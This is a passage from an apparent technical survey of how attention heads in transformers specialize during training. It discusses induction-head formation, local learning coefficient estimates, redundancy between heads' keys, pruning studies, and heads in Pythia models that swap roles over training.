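| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | What the loss did |
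|---|---|---|
| Nothing | all three parts | plateau, then a drop |
| Previous-token information | matching and copying | a drop just over a third as long |
| Copying | previous-token information and matching | short plateau, then a drop about a quarter as long |
| Previous-token information and copying | matching | close to a smooth decline |
| Previous-token information and matching | copying | smooth decline |

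So the plateau largely disappears when the network has only one part left to learn. Singh and colleagues explain this with a model in which three sets of weights multiply one another. In its simplest form, each set is one number and their product should equal 1, so the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2$. Gradient descent changes $a$ at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt} = (1-abc)\,bc$$

While $b$ and $c$ are small, improving $a$ hardly reduces the loss, so $a$ barely changes. The same is true of $b$ and $c$. If every number that still has to be learned starts at 0.01 and the others are already 1, the equation gives these times:

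| Numbers left to learn | Time until the product reaches 0.5 | Share of that time spent below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 6% |
| 2 | 4.6 | 68% |
| 3 | 99 | 98% |

With three numbers, the product barely changes for 98% of the time and then rises quickly. The plateau is near a saddle point, as in the classic theory, but nothing splits when the network leaves it, because all three numbers grow together throughout.

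This explanation also accounts for how the task affects when the loss drops. When Singh and colleagues increased the number of image classes, matching became slower to learn but copying did not. Increasing the number of labels made copying slower to learn instead. Either change delayed the drop in the full model.

The experiments used a tiny model, but Olsson and colleagues' results in language models are consistent with them. When they altered the keys to make the first step easier, the phase change came earlier. It is less clear whether the explanation applies to BERT. A head that links a verb to its object doesn't obviously depend on a specific head in an earlier layer, although it may need good information from earlier layers about which words are verbs.

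### Were the heads interchangeable beforehand?

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes head specialization as symmetry breaking and says that heads are interchangeable before training or very early in it. This is true in the sense of permutation symmetry, but that symmetry holds at every step of training, even after the heads have specialized, so it can't explain why they specialize when they do.

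We can't tell from when the loss drops whether the heads went through a symmetric phase. The same drop could occur if the heads shared a function and then split, if they were all nearly useless until one began to work, or if they already had different functions and some of them changed.

The available measurements of induction fit the shared-function account poorly. Aoyama and colleagues describe an initial stage in which the prefix-matching score of a model's best head stays around zero. Every other head must then score near zero too, so the heads are alike only in that none of them has learned this function. This is closer to the linear-attention models of in-context regression, in which heads stay near zero until each learns in turn, than to the plateau of the two-unit student.

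The heads might still share some other function before the drop, such as attending to nearby tokens. Tracking the best head for each function would miss this. Detecting it would require comparing all the heads in a layer with one another, starting well before the loss drops.

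## Do heads start out alike and then diverge?

In small transformers, attention heads look alike early in training and diverge later, but it is harder to tell whether they ever had the same function. Most of the evidence comes from a measure of how freely a head's weights can change, and two heads can score the same on it while doing different things or nothing useful.

### The local learning coefficient

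Many different settings of a network's weights give the same loss. For example, rotating a head's queries and keys together changes nothing, and neither does changing a weight the network doesn't use. The local learning coefficient measures how freely the weights can change around a given setting without raising the loss. A lower coefficient means there are more ways to change them.

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it through volume. Let $w^*$ be a minimum of the loss, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks,

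$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the coefficient. (Some cases need an extra logarithmic factor.) Halving $\epsilon$ divides the volume by $2^\lambda$, so it takes about $\lambda$ more bits of information to specify weights that good. This is why researchers treat the coefficient as a measure of complexity. These are its values for some losses with two weights:

| Loss near the minimum | $\lambda$ |
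|---|---|
| $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | 1 |
| $w_1^2 + w_2^4$ | 3/4 |
| $w_1^2$ (the second weight has no effect) | 1/2 |
| $w_1^2\,w_2^4$ | 1/4 |

A direction along which the loss rises quadratically adds 1/2 to the coefficient, however steep the rise, and a completely flat direction adds nothing. In the last row, the loss stays at zero whenever either weight is zero, so the weights can change a lot without raising the loss. Because flat directions add nothing, the coefficient doesn't depend on the arbitrary internal coordinates that make raw query matrices hard to compare.

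### How to estimate it

Nobody can calculate the volume directly for a large network. Lau and colleagues instead estimate how much the loss rises when the weights wander near $w^*$:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\,\Big[\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_n(w)\big] - \ell_n(w^*)\Big]$$

Here $\ell_n$ is the average loss on $n$ examples, and the expectation is over weights $w$ drawn with probability proportional to

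$$\exp\!\Big(-n\beta\,\ell_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2\Big)$$

The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the draw favors a low loss, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly it favors weights close to $w^*$.

To draw the weights, a program starts from a checkpoint and takes many small steps. Each step moves the weights down the gradient for a small batch of data, pulls them slightly back toward the checkpoint, and adds random noise. The program averages the loss over these steps, subtracts the checkpoint's loss, and multiplies the difference by $n\beta$.

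Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted the local learning coefficient to single heads. The weight-refined version varies only one head's weights and keeps all the others fixed. The data-refined version uses the loss on one kind of data, such as computer code. Combining the two gives, for example, one head's coefficient on code.

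The definition assumes that $w^*$ is a local minimum, but a network in mid-training usually isn't at one. The weights could then wander to a lower loss, which would push the estimate down, even below zero. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, got stable estimates throughout training by keeping the weights close to the checkpoint, but they say that why this works in theory is an open problem. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) reports that the refined estimate worked for a whole block of hidden units but was negative for a single dead unit, and that settings calibrated on one model did not transfer to another.

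The size of the estimates is also uncertain. Lau and colleagues' estimates matched the known values for networks without activation functions, with up to 100 million parameters. The true values for transformers are unknown, so Wang and colleagues trust only the ordering, meaning that a head with a higher estimate than another probably has a higher true coefficient too.

Even the ordering of heads may partly reflect how steep the loss is, which does not affect the true coefficient. By the formula above, a quadratic direction with second derivative $h$ adds $\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h+\gamma}$ to the estimate instead of 1/2. With Wang and colleagues' settings ($n\beta = 30$ and $\gamma = 200$), this term is 0.47 for $h = 100$ but 0.07 for $h = 1$. They did find that the final ordering of heads was similar to the ordering by total steepness.

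### Five stages in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues used the coefficient of a whole model to divide its training into stages. The model had about 3 million parameters, in two layers of eight attention heads each, with no layers of ordinary hidden units. They placed the boundaries where the coefficient leveled off:

| Stage | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | The model learned which token tends to follow the current one |
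| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It began to use word order and learned common sequences of three or four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads began to form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and predictions late in a text improved |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

*Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the coefficient as jumping at discrete moments when a new piece of internal structure forms. In this model the changes were slower, and the formation of induction heads alone took thousands of steps.

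The stage boundaries are not clearly visible in the language model's loss. This is evidence against Prediction 2, which requires a plateau in the loss, not in the coefficient. The bump that Olsson and colleagues saw in similar models was a faster fall in the loss, not a plateau. The loss on code shows the formation of induction heads more clearly. In a second transformer, which Hoogland and colleagues trained on in-context linear regression, two of the boundaries are clearly visible in the loss.

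The language model's coefficient fell during LM3, although the model was learning something new. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that this may be related to interaction between heads. But a fall in the coefficient isn't a reliable sign of specialization. In the regression model, the largest falls came as many weights in the normalization layers shrank to zero, which also makes the output insensitive to other weights.

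### Sixteen heads of four types

Wang and colleagues measured the coefficient of each head in the same language model. They first sorted the heads by what each head did at the end of training. They could identify some types by where the heads attended. For the others, they replaced each head's output with its average and looked at which tokens became harder to predict.

| Type | What the heads do | Number of heads |
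|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | attend to the token just before | 2 in the first layer |
| Current-token | attend to the current token | 1 in the first layer |
| Induction | continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the text | 2 in the second layer |
| Multigram | help predict common token sequences, sometimes with gaps, such as "neither ... nor" | 5 in the first layer, 6 in the second |

Early in training, the heads' curves were similar. They then gradually diverged, and heads of the same type ended up with curves of similar height and shape. Second-layer heads with simple jobs, such as induction or matching brackets, had lower coefficients than those that had memorized many sequences.

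A clustering algorithm given only the curves recovered most of these types. In the second layer, it separated the two induction heads from the six multigram heads, which a random division into groups of two and six would do one time in 28. The clusters from this run also mostly fit three further training runs, though in one of them a previous-token head fell in the same cluster as the current-token head. However, the researchers chose the number of clusters by eye, and the algorithm used curves from the whole of training. The result is good evidence that different types of head develop differently, but it doesn't show how early they can be told apart.

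The heads diverged at different times. Wang and colleagues switched off heads at different checkpoints and found that the current-token head became more important from the end of LM2, and the previous-token heads during LM4. The curve of one first-layer head, which for a time attended mainly to spaces, had already separated from those of the other multigram heads during the first three stages. This looks more like the staged separation in the solvable attention models than the single split of the two-unit student.

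The similar start is weak evidence for a symmetric phase. During LM1 the model learns to predict the next token from the current one, which doesn't require attention, so the heads may have had similar coefficients because none of them was contributing much. By step 8,500 their functions differed. One head in the first layer was helping to complete words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transient", while another was predicting "ago" after a span of time. If the heads ever shared a useful function, they probably did so in LM2 or LM3, but similar coefficients can't establish that.

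### Two induction heads that differ on code

The two induction heads are the clearest example of why equal coefficients don't imply equal functions. At the end of training, their coefficients were nearly identical on ordinary text, but one head's was significantly higher on code. Wang and colleagues inferred that this head had specialized in patterns common in code, and tested this by replacing each head's output with its average. The predictions that worsened most without the "code" head involved more punctuation and special characters.

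The measurements on code also suggested that the code head formed several thousand steps after the other head. Removing each head in turn supported this, because the heads began to contribute to in-context learning at different times. Someone who measured only ordinary text at the end of training could have mistaken the two heads for duplicates.

This is some of the better evidence for specialization in a language model, since the heads differ in what they are useful for, not just in their weights. But it doesn't show that one function split into two. The earlier head was working before the later one caught up, so they may never have been interchangeable. Models of this kind also don't always need two such heads, since two of the four training runs developed a pair of induction heads and the other two developed only one.

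### Heads in Pythia-1.4B

*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports a measurement closer to the overlap $R$, in a larger model. The paper analyzes a transformer with one attention matrix per layer and very small starting weights to work out what attention should learn first from natural text. For a limited number of early steps, every layer's query-key matrix grows toward the same matrix, which can be computed from the training text. That matrix roughly records how well one token predicts what comes after another.

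In their equations, the output matrix grows in proportion to the number of steps, the value matrices to the square of that number, and the query-key matrices to its fourth power. Attention patterns develop last because the gradient that shapes them depends on the other matrices.

In a three-layer model trained on simple stories, the weights followed the prediction closely. With a fairly high learning rate, each matrix still had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with its predicted form after 100 epochs, when the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35.

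Im and colleagues then compared Pythia-1.4B with the same kind of prediction. Early in training, the average attention across a layer's heads strongly matched the prediction in every layer except the first, but it later drifted away. They also measured individual heads in layers 2, 13 and 24. Heads in layer 13 spread apart fastest, and some stayed much closer to the predicted pattern than others. The match developed later in layer 2. Im and colleagues suggest that specialization begins in the middle layers, although they measured individual heads in only one middle layer.

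This is better evidence of shared early learning than similar coefficients are, because the heads have a clearly nonzero overlap with something in the data. It fits the first half of the specialization signature fairly well, but it doesn't confirm Prediction 2, because heads that overlap equally with one pattern could still differ in everything else. The later spread is evidence only of differentiation.

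Some of the match may also come from the method. To compare a head with the prediction, the researchers multiply its query-key product by the model's representations of all the tokens, which are the same for every head in a layer. Even a head with random weights would pick up some structure from those representations. Running the same comparison with random heads would show how much of the match this explains.

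### Two heads that learn to sort

The closest match to the signature comes from a much simpler task. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained a one-layer transformer with two heads to sort lists of ten numbers between 0 and 50. For each number the model outputs, a head can attend to the next larger number in the list and copy it. They could read from the weights which numbers each head copied, and so directly measure how the heads divided the task.

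Training had three stages:

1. For about the first hundred steps, the loss fell steeply and the coefficient rose.
2. The loss and the coefficient then stayed fairly constant, while the two heads copied partly overlapping ranges of numbers.
3. Finally, the heads divided the numbers between them, each taking several separate ranges. The loss dropped and the coefficient fell.

This matches Predictions 3 and 4 well, and at least resembles the plateau in Prediction 2. But the heads overlapped only partly during the flat stretch, so they were less symmetric than the units of the two-unit student.

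The coefficient fell, which is a problem for a simple reading of the theory. If two hidden units are duplicates, a network can shift outgoing weight from one to the other without changing its output. It loses this freedom when the units diverge, so leaving a symmetric state should tend to raise the coefficient. Hoogland and colleagues note that existing theories of learning in stages describe increasing complexity and don't account for the decreases. Urdshals and Urdshals describe the divided solution as simpler because the heads no longer handle overlapping ranges. That is plausible, but it suggests that the overlapping heads were two somewhat different, untidy solutions rather than two copies of one.

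A model with a single head gives further reason to doubt that the split between heads caused the loss drop. Its loss also fell quickly, stayed fairly constant for a while and then fell again, and its coefficient fell slightly. The split could still account for part of the loss drop in the two-head model, but Singh and colleagues' experiments with single induction heads also cast doubt on this explanation.

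The training data determined whether the heads split the numbers between them. On lists with smaller and less varied gaps between neighboring numbers, the heads began to divide the range, but one head's share kept shrinking. That head eventually switched to suppressing the numbers that the other head copied. Removing it then had no effect on accuracy and raised the loss only slightly, so the heads had become very different even though only one contributed much to performance. With still less variation in the gaps, the weaker head became almost inactive.

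Adding heads didn't produce a finer division. With three or four heads, two typically split the range of numbers between them while the others copied or suppressed the whole range. The overlapping stage disappeared when the researchers removed layer normalization, which rescales each token's vector, but kept weight decay.

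## Does redundancy between heads fall during pretraining?

Heads diverge in many ways during training, but their keys become more redundant with each other. Keys are the lists of numbers that a head compares with its queries. A simple formula can often predict one head's keys from another's in a trained language model, but not in an untrained one.

### Predicting one head's keys from another's

This finding comes from *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026). The researchers ran 150 passages of web text, about 30,000 tokens, through several language models and recorded every head's queries, keys and values. They then used regression to predict a target head's key $\mathbf{k}_t$ for each token from a reference head's key $\mathbf{k}_r$ for the same token. The regression finds the single matrix $C$ that makes $\mathbf{k}_r C$ as close as possible to $\mathbf{k}_t$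 on average, and the score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared error of the prediction}}{\text{variance of the target head's keys}}$$

An $R^2$ of 1 is a perfect prediction, and an $R^2$ of 0 is no better than always guessing the target's average key. The reference head had to be in the target's layer or an earlier one. To use several reference heads, the researchers joined their keys into one longer list, choosing the heads that predicted the target best individually. These are the results for keys in Llama-3.1 8B:

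| Model | Reference heads | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1 | below 0.05 on average |
| Trained | 1 | median 0.57 |
| Trained | 3 | mean 0.71 |
| Trained | 5 | mean 0.76 |

Overfitting can't explain the last row. Each key has 128 entries, so five heads supply 640 predictors, and with 30,000 tokens those would give an $R^2$ of only about 0.02 by chance. The level for single pairs is less certain. The median is about 0.50 in another of the paper's analyses, and an analysis that groups pairs by the distance between their layers gives means of only 0.25 to 0.29, which are still far above the untrained value.

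### Why random heads predict each other badly

The paper also proves a theorem about untrained heads. Suppose a layer's input $\mathbf{x}$ is a list of $m$ independent random numbers with variance one, and two heads have random key matrices $A$ and $B$ with $m$ rows and $k$ columns, where $k$ is at most $m/2$. With a probability that quickly approaches 1 as $m$ grows, every choice of $C$ leaves an error of at least

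$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}^\top A C - \mathbf{x}^\top B\|^2 \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,k(m-k)$$

This is because the reference head's key carries information about only $k$ of the $m$ directions in which the input can vary. Each column of $B$ points in a random direction, so on average only a fraction $k/m$ of its squared length lies within those $k$ directions, and no choice of $C$ can recover the rest.

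The target's keys have a variance of about $mk$, so the bound guarantees only that $R^2$ is below roughly 0.5, which is close to the trained median. But the proof also gives the average error, $k(m-k)$, which implies an $R^2$ of about $k/m$. For Llama-3.1 8B, with $k = 128$ and $m = 4{,}096$, that $R^2$ is 0.03, in line with the measurement. With five random reference heads, $R^2$ would be about 0.16, compared with 0.76 after training.

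### Following OLMo-2 through training

The researchers then followed OLMo-2-7B, an open model with public checkpoints, from about one billion to four trillion training tokens. Predictability within layers rose steadily. At first, nearly every head's best predictor was in a different layer, but by steps 50,000 to 100,000, roughly 5% to 10% of the way through training, most were in the same layer.

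OLMo-2-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, and on average about one in eight of a head's possible references is in its own layer. The share of references in the same layer starts at about this chance level and later rises to a majority, probably because heads in the same layer read the same input, so similar weights give them similar keys.

To find out whether the weights had in fact become more alike, the researchers measured the overlap dimension. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its columns span. If $W_1, \dots, W_H$ are the key matrices of a layer's $H$ heads, and $W$ is the wide matrix made by placing them side by side, then

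$$\mathrm{OD} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathrm{rank}(W_h) - \mathrm{rank}(W)$$

Suppose a layer has four heads, each with a matrix of rank 2, and the joined matrix has rank 6. The overlap dimension is 8 − 6 = 2, whether two of the heads use the same two directions or two pairs of heads share one direction each.

At step 100, the heads in a layer shared fewer than five directions in each of their keys, queries and values. The overlap then grew fastest between keys and more slowly between queries, while the overlap between values stayed low throughout. The paper describes the values as nearly orthogonal, but a low overlap dimension shows only that the directions are linearly independent, since two directions 10 degrees apart still count as two. The results also depend on a numerical threshold, because trained weights are almost never exactly dependent and a program has to ignore tiny differences to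 find any overlap.

In the two-unit student, the units become more similar as training approaches the plateau, then less similar as they specialize. In OLMo-2, redundancy between heads' keys rises and shows no lasting fall over four trillion tokens, though the checkpoints are too far apart to rule out a brief dip. Whether this counts against specialization depends on what heads with predictable keys can still do differently.

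### Heads can share keys and attend to different tokens

Suppose two heads have identical keys, and each key has two entries, one for whether the token is a verb and one for whether it starts with a capital letter. If the first head's queries use only the first entry and the second head's use only the second, the first head attends to verbs and the second to capitalized tokens. Their keys have an $R^2$ of 1, but their attention patterns have little in common.

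The same holds for any pair of heads with perfectly predictable keys. If $\mathbf{k}_2 = \mathbf{k}_1 C$, the second head's score for a token is

$$\mathbf{q}_2 \cdot \mathbf{k}_2 = (C\mathbf{q}_2)\cdot\mathbf{k}_1$$

leaving aside position encoding. The second head is therefore equivalent to one that uses the first head's keys with different queries. A high $R^2$ means that two heads have access to the same information about each token, not that they use it in the same way. Their value matrices, and so their outputs, can differ too.

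Many models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads have their own queries but share one set of keys and values. Llama-3.1 8B has 32 heads per layer but only eight sets of keys, so its $R^2$ values compare these sets rather than individual heads. In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-1.7B, which also uses grouped-query attention. On a task that required finding information in a long text, a few heads in a layer contributed substantially to the correct answer, while many others in that layer contributed almost nothing.

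Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2020) found earlier evidence, in *Multi-Head Attention*, that heads use common keys. They joined the query and key matrices of all the heads in each BERT layer. A third of the dimensions captured almost all the strength of the joined query-key product, although single heads used their own dimensions fairly evenly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the product of two random matrices of that size would already have close to 90% of its strength (measured by sums of squares) in a third of its dimensions. More convincingly, models built with shared key and query dimensions needed only a quarter as many for the same accuracy.

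Heads' attention patterns also become more distinctive during training, at least in other models. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measures how unevenly Pythia's heads attend to different types of token. A head's attention varied across types by a factor of only about 1.5 at initialization, as random weights would produce, and by a factor of more than 20 by the end of training. Up to step 128, average attention hardly changed, even though the loss fell steeply. The heads were alike then only because none had learned to attend selectively, so this early fall in the loss is not the shared learning that Prediction 1 describes.

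*Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026) uses another measure, attention entropy, which is high when a head spreads its attention over many tokens. The paper treats variation in entropy between heads in a layer as a sign of differentiation, and found that it developed slowly and steadily in shallow layers. But entropy depends heavily on attention sinks, tokens that attract attention whatever the text is about. *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?* (2026) tested ten pretrained models and found that excluding the sink changed whether entropy rose or fell from one layer to the next in 9% to 47% of cases.

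There is also evidence that different heads can attend to the same parts of a text. *ProxyAttn* (2025) saves computation on long texts by using a few representative heads to estimate which parts are important for the others. In a Llama model, one representative head was enough for all 32 with no loss of performance, while a Qwen model needed about four. Heads may therefore focus on the same parts of a text but still divide their attention differently within them.

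### Uneven activations could also raise $R^2$

Training might raise $R^2$ without making any two heads' weights more similar. The theorem assumes that a layer's input varies equally in all directions, but a trained model's activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Every head then responds to the same few high-variance directions, just as two units with nearly perpendicular weights can have highly correlated responses.

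The effect could be large. If all the variance of the input were spread evenly over 256 of its 4,096 directions, the same geometric argument would give two heads with random key matrices an $R^2$ of 128/256, or 0.5, instead of 0.03. This is an inference that the researchers did not test. They compared a trained model with an untrained one, and the two differ in both weights and activations. A direct test would pass a trained model's activations through random key matrices of the same size and measure $R^2$ again.

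The overlap dimension depends only on the weights, so uneven activations can't easily explain its growth. They may do more to explain why the values were also predictable, even though their weights hardly overlapped.

One of the paper's other experiments gives some support to this distinction. If one head's weights were an exact linear function of another's, a single matrix $C$ would work on any text. If the prediction relied on the activations, a matrix fitted to one kind of text might fail on another. The researchers replaced half the keys, half the values or both in a version of Llama-3.1 8B with predictions, then measured its accuracy on programming problems:

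| What they replaced | Matrices fitted to math problems | Matrices fitted to code |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Half the keys | 51.8% | 45.7% |
| Half the values | 42.7% | 49.4% |
| Half of both | 20.1% | 39.6% |

Matrices fitted to code worked better than matrices fitted to math for values, but not for keys. We would expect this if keys are predictable partly because of aligned weights, and values mostly because of the activations. But the benchmark has only 164 problems, so the differences of six or seven points in the middle rows could be due to chance.

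*Learning to Forget Attention* (2026) measures a different kind of redundancy, which is how well a linear formula can predict a layer's attention output for a token from that token's own activations before the attention step. In a GPT-2 model trained from scratch, this redundancy also rose, from 0.52 at step 10,000 to 0.72 at step 300,000. The measure doesn't compare heads with one another, and uneven activations could also raise it.

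### Removing heads altogether

A predictable head isn't necessarily replaceable, because the part of it that other heads can't predict can still be important. Replacing half the keys and values with predictions lowered average accuracy on five benchmarks by 4.5 percentage points in Falcon3-10B, 5.5 in Qwen3-32B and 9.9 in Llama-3.1 8B.

Researchers had studied replaceability much earlier by pruning heads, or permanently removing them. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) switched off the 96 encoder heads (those that process the source sentence) of an English-to-French translation model one at a time. Only eight of the removals changed translation quality significantly, and half of those improved it. Removing many heads together did more harm. The researchers could prune about 20% of all the translation model's heads, and 40% of BERT's, before performance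 dropped noticeably.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, pruned much further by letting the network adapt. They gave each head a gate that could switch it off, added a penalty for open gates to the loss, and continued training. Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English-to-Russian model lowered its BLEU score, which rates translation quality from 0 to 100, by only 0.15 points. Heads with recognizable functions, such as attending to a neighboring word or following a grammatical relation, were pruned last. As the number of heads shrank, some of the remaining ones took on extra functions, such as heads for neighboring words that began to track grammar as well. The high pruning rate therefore partly reflects retraining and doesn't mean that the 38 heads had been useless duplicates.

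Spare heads may also help a network learn. Voita and colleagues compared networks that started with all their heads and were pruned later with networks trained from scratch with the same small number of heads. For the most heavily pruned designs, the networks trained from scratch scored 0.4 to 0.5 BLEU points lower.

Michel and colleagues also pruned a smaller German-to-English model at every epoch, always starting with the heads that seemed least important. In the first two epochs, performance fell in proportion to the share of heads they removed, which suggests that all the heads mattered about equally. From epoch 10 onward, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85% to 90% of the original score.

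A symmetric phase would produce equal importance early in training. But heads with different functions could also be equally important, and the importance scores may be unreliable in a network that has barely learned to translate. The later change agrees with the key measurements in one respect, since the network had more dispensable heads after training than near the start. These heads need not be duplicates, because some may contribute little.

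### Designs that change how much heads share

Some recent designs do seem to reduce redundancy. In the Differential Transformer, each head computes two attention patterns and subtracts one from the other:

$$\left[\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_1K_1^\top}{\sqrt d}\right) - \lambda\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_2K_2^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)\right]V$$

Here $Q_1$, $K_1$, $Q_2$ and $K_2$ hold two sets of queries and keys, $V$ holds the values, $d$ is the length of each query, and $\lambda$ is a learned number. This design usually has half as many heads, each twice as wide. That difference might have explained the lower redundancy that Kong and colleagues found, so they trained a standard transformer with the same number and width of heads. Its attention patterns did not become less redundant.

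Part of the reduction may be an arithmetic effect of the subtraction. Kong and colleagues found that the two patterns within a head agree most on unimportant tokens, so subtraction removes attention that many heads have in common. If two heads each put 60% of their attention on a separator token and the rest on a single word that differs between them, their patterns have a cosine similarity of 0.69. Removing only the attention to the separator would lower the cosine to 0, although each head would still attend to the same word as before. The lower CKA between the heads' outputs is better evidence of reduced redundancy, because tokens like the separator tend to contribute little to those outputs.

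Kong and colleagues also added a similar subtraction to the heads of pretrained models and trained them briefly. Redundancy between the heads fell, and a three-billion-parameter Llama model's average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 60.2 to 64.2. About 90% of that gain came from two benchmarks, so it is weak evidence that lower redundancy helps in general. Kong and colleagues measured redundancy only in finished models, so their results don't show whether it falls during training or is low from the start.

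Another approach is to penalize redundancy directly. Chakrabarti and Balachundar (2026), in *Multi-Head Attention is a Multi-Player Game*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model with a penalty on correlated heads. Despite the penalty, their measure of coupling rose within some groups of heads and hardly changed between groups. The measure compares raw output matrices, which depend on each head's arbitrary internal coordinates, so it is a poor guide to whether the heads' functions became more similar. The model's scores on hallucination tests improved by 8% on average.

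We also have no general reason to expect training to minimize redundancy, because sharing between heads can improve performance. *Interleaved Head Attention* (Duvvuri, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) lets each head use mixtures of all the heads' queries, keys and values. Models with this design did 10% to 20% better than standard ones at finding one particular item among many similar ones in a long text. In *Knocking-Heads Attention* (2025), the heads start isolated and gradually learn to exchange information through shared weights. Even differential attention can involve more sharing. In *Grouped Differential Attention* (2025), several groups of heads use the same small set of subtracted patterns.

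## Do heads keep the roles they first take?

Attention heads often lose their first roles. In several language models with public checkpoints, some heads contribute a lot to a task early in training and almost nothing later, while the model's performance on that task hardly changes.

In the classic theory, the student's two units can't exchange roles. They would have to pass through a state that favors neither matching, where the error is above zero, and gradient descent with small steps doesn't raise the error to get there. Spare heads remove this obstacle because a network can shift work between two heads that supply the same information without changing its loss, as it can with duplicate hidden units. Redundancy makes the exchange possible, but it doesn't explain why training would favor the second head.

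### Subject-verb agreement in Pythia

After "The keys to the cabinet", a language model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". To do so, it has to carry information from "keys" to the end of the phrase. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) traced which heads carry this information in Pythia-1B and in ten training runs of Pythia-410M with different random seeds.

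Their basic measure is the agreement gap $G$, the average logarithm of how many times likelier the correct verb is than the incorrect one. For any head, they then compute

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G - G_{\text{avg}}}{G} \qquad\qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{G - G_{\text{swap}}}{G - G_{\text{opp}}}$$

$G_{\text{avg}}$ is the gap after they replace the head's output with its average over many sentences. $G_{\text{swap}}$ is the gap after they replace it with the head's output on the opposite sentence, here "The key to the cabinet". $G_{\text{opp}}$ is the intact model's preference for the original verb on the opposite sentence, so it is normally negative. A sufficiency of 100% means that swapping this one head's output has the same effect as swapping the subject.

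At the end of training, Pythia-1B has a gap of 3.48, which makes the correct verb about 32 times as likely as the incorrect one. Averaging the output of one head in layer 13 lowers the gap to 1.15, so the head's necessity is (3.48 − 1.15)/3.48, or 67%. Swapping its output reverses the gap to −1.25. Since $G_{\text{opp}}$ is −3.48, the head's sufficiency is (3.48 + 1.25)/(3.48 + 3.48), or 68%.

But this head did almost nothing when the model first learned agreement. Pythia-1B got 99.0% of the sentence pairs right at step 2,000 and 94.8% at step 143,000, the end of training. Over the same period, the lower of each head's two scores changed like this (L15H7 is head 7 in layer 15, counting from zero):

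| Step | L15H7 | L15H2 | L13H7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49% | 31% | under 4% |
| 5,000 | 51% | 24% | 12% |
| 8,000 | 43% | 18% | 22% |
| 18,000 | 25% | 15% | 41% |
| 50,000 | 9% | 14% | 55% |
| 143,000 | 4% | 14% | 67% |

The change was gradual, and anyone who tracked only the total of the three scores would miss it, because they add up to roughly 80% at every checkpoint. Tracing L13H7 back from the finished model would also be misleading, because it would date specialization for agreement to about step 18,000, long after the model had learned the task.

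None of the 11 models had the same top three heads at step 2,000 and step 143,000. This is a strict test, because the third head may matter little. In Pythia-1B, the third-ranked head scored only 7% at step 2,000 and 6% at the end. The top head stayed the same in four of the ten Pythia-410M runs. Two of the other six runs had sudden spikes in the loss, so the top head stayed the same in half of the eight runs without spikes.

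Yao and colleagues don't know why the leading head changes. They suggest that the early circuit (the set of heads and hidden units that performs the task) may serve as a scaffold for a more specialized one. In Pythia-1B, the head that leads later in training may have an advantage because two further layers of hidden units come after it, while the heads that lead early are in the last layer. But the change had no consistent direction across the Pythia-410M runs. The new leading head was in an earlier layer than the old one in three runs, a later layer in two, and the same layer in one.

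### The hidden units mostly stay

The hidden units that detect the subject's number were more stable than the heads. Yao and colleagues ranked these units by importance and counted how many they needed to reach 50% on both measures. For Pythia-1B, the count fell from about 555 at step 2,000 to 21 at step 18,000, and was 31 at the end. The final 31 included 18 of the 21 units from step 18,000.

To find out which head used a unit's information, the researchers changed the unit's activation, then repeated the change while blocking one head's input from that unit. Blocking L15H7 removed much of the effect early in training, but later it was blocking L13H7 that did so. The units kept supplying the same information, but a different head carried it to the verb.

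One of the disturbed runs is an exception. It needed 12 hidden units at step 50,000 and 30 entirely different ones at the end. Its loss spiked around step 83,000, but its accuracy on agreement did not drop. A model can therefore switch to a completely different set of hidden units without a visible change in its behavior.

A model can also keep the same method while changing which heads carry it out. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, gave Pythia models sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". One head in Pythia-160M began copying the correct name after about 4 billion training tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the sequence of steps that led to the answer stayed the same for the rest of training.

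Some heads become harmful to a task they once helped with. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) reports two such heads in one layer of its model. Both contributed to a task early in training, but by step 32,000 removing either one improved performance. A third head in that layer was still helping at the end.

### Ambiguous words in Pythia-14M and 410M

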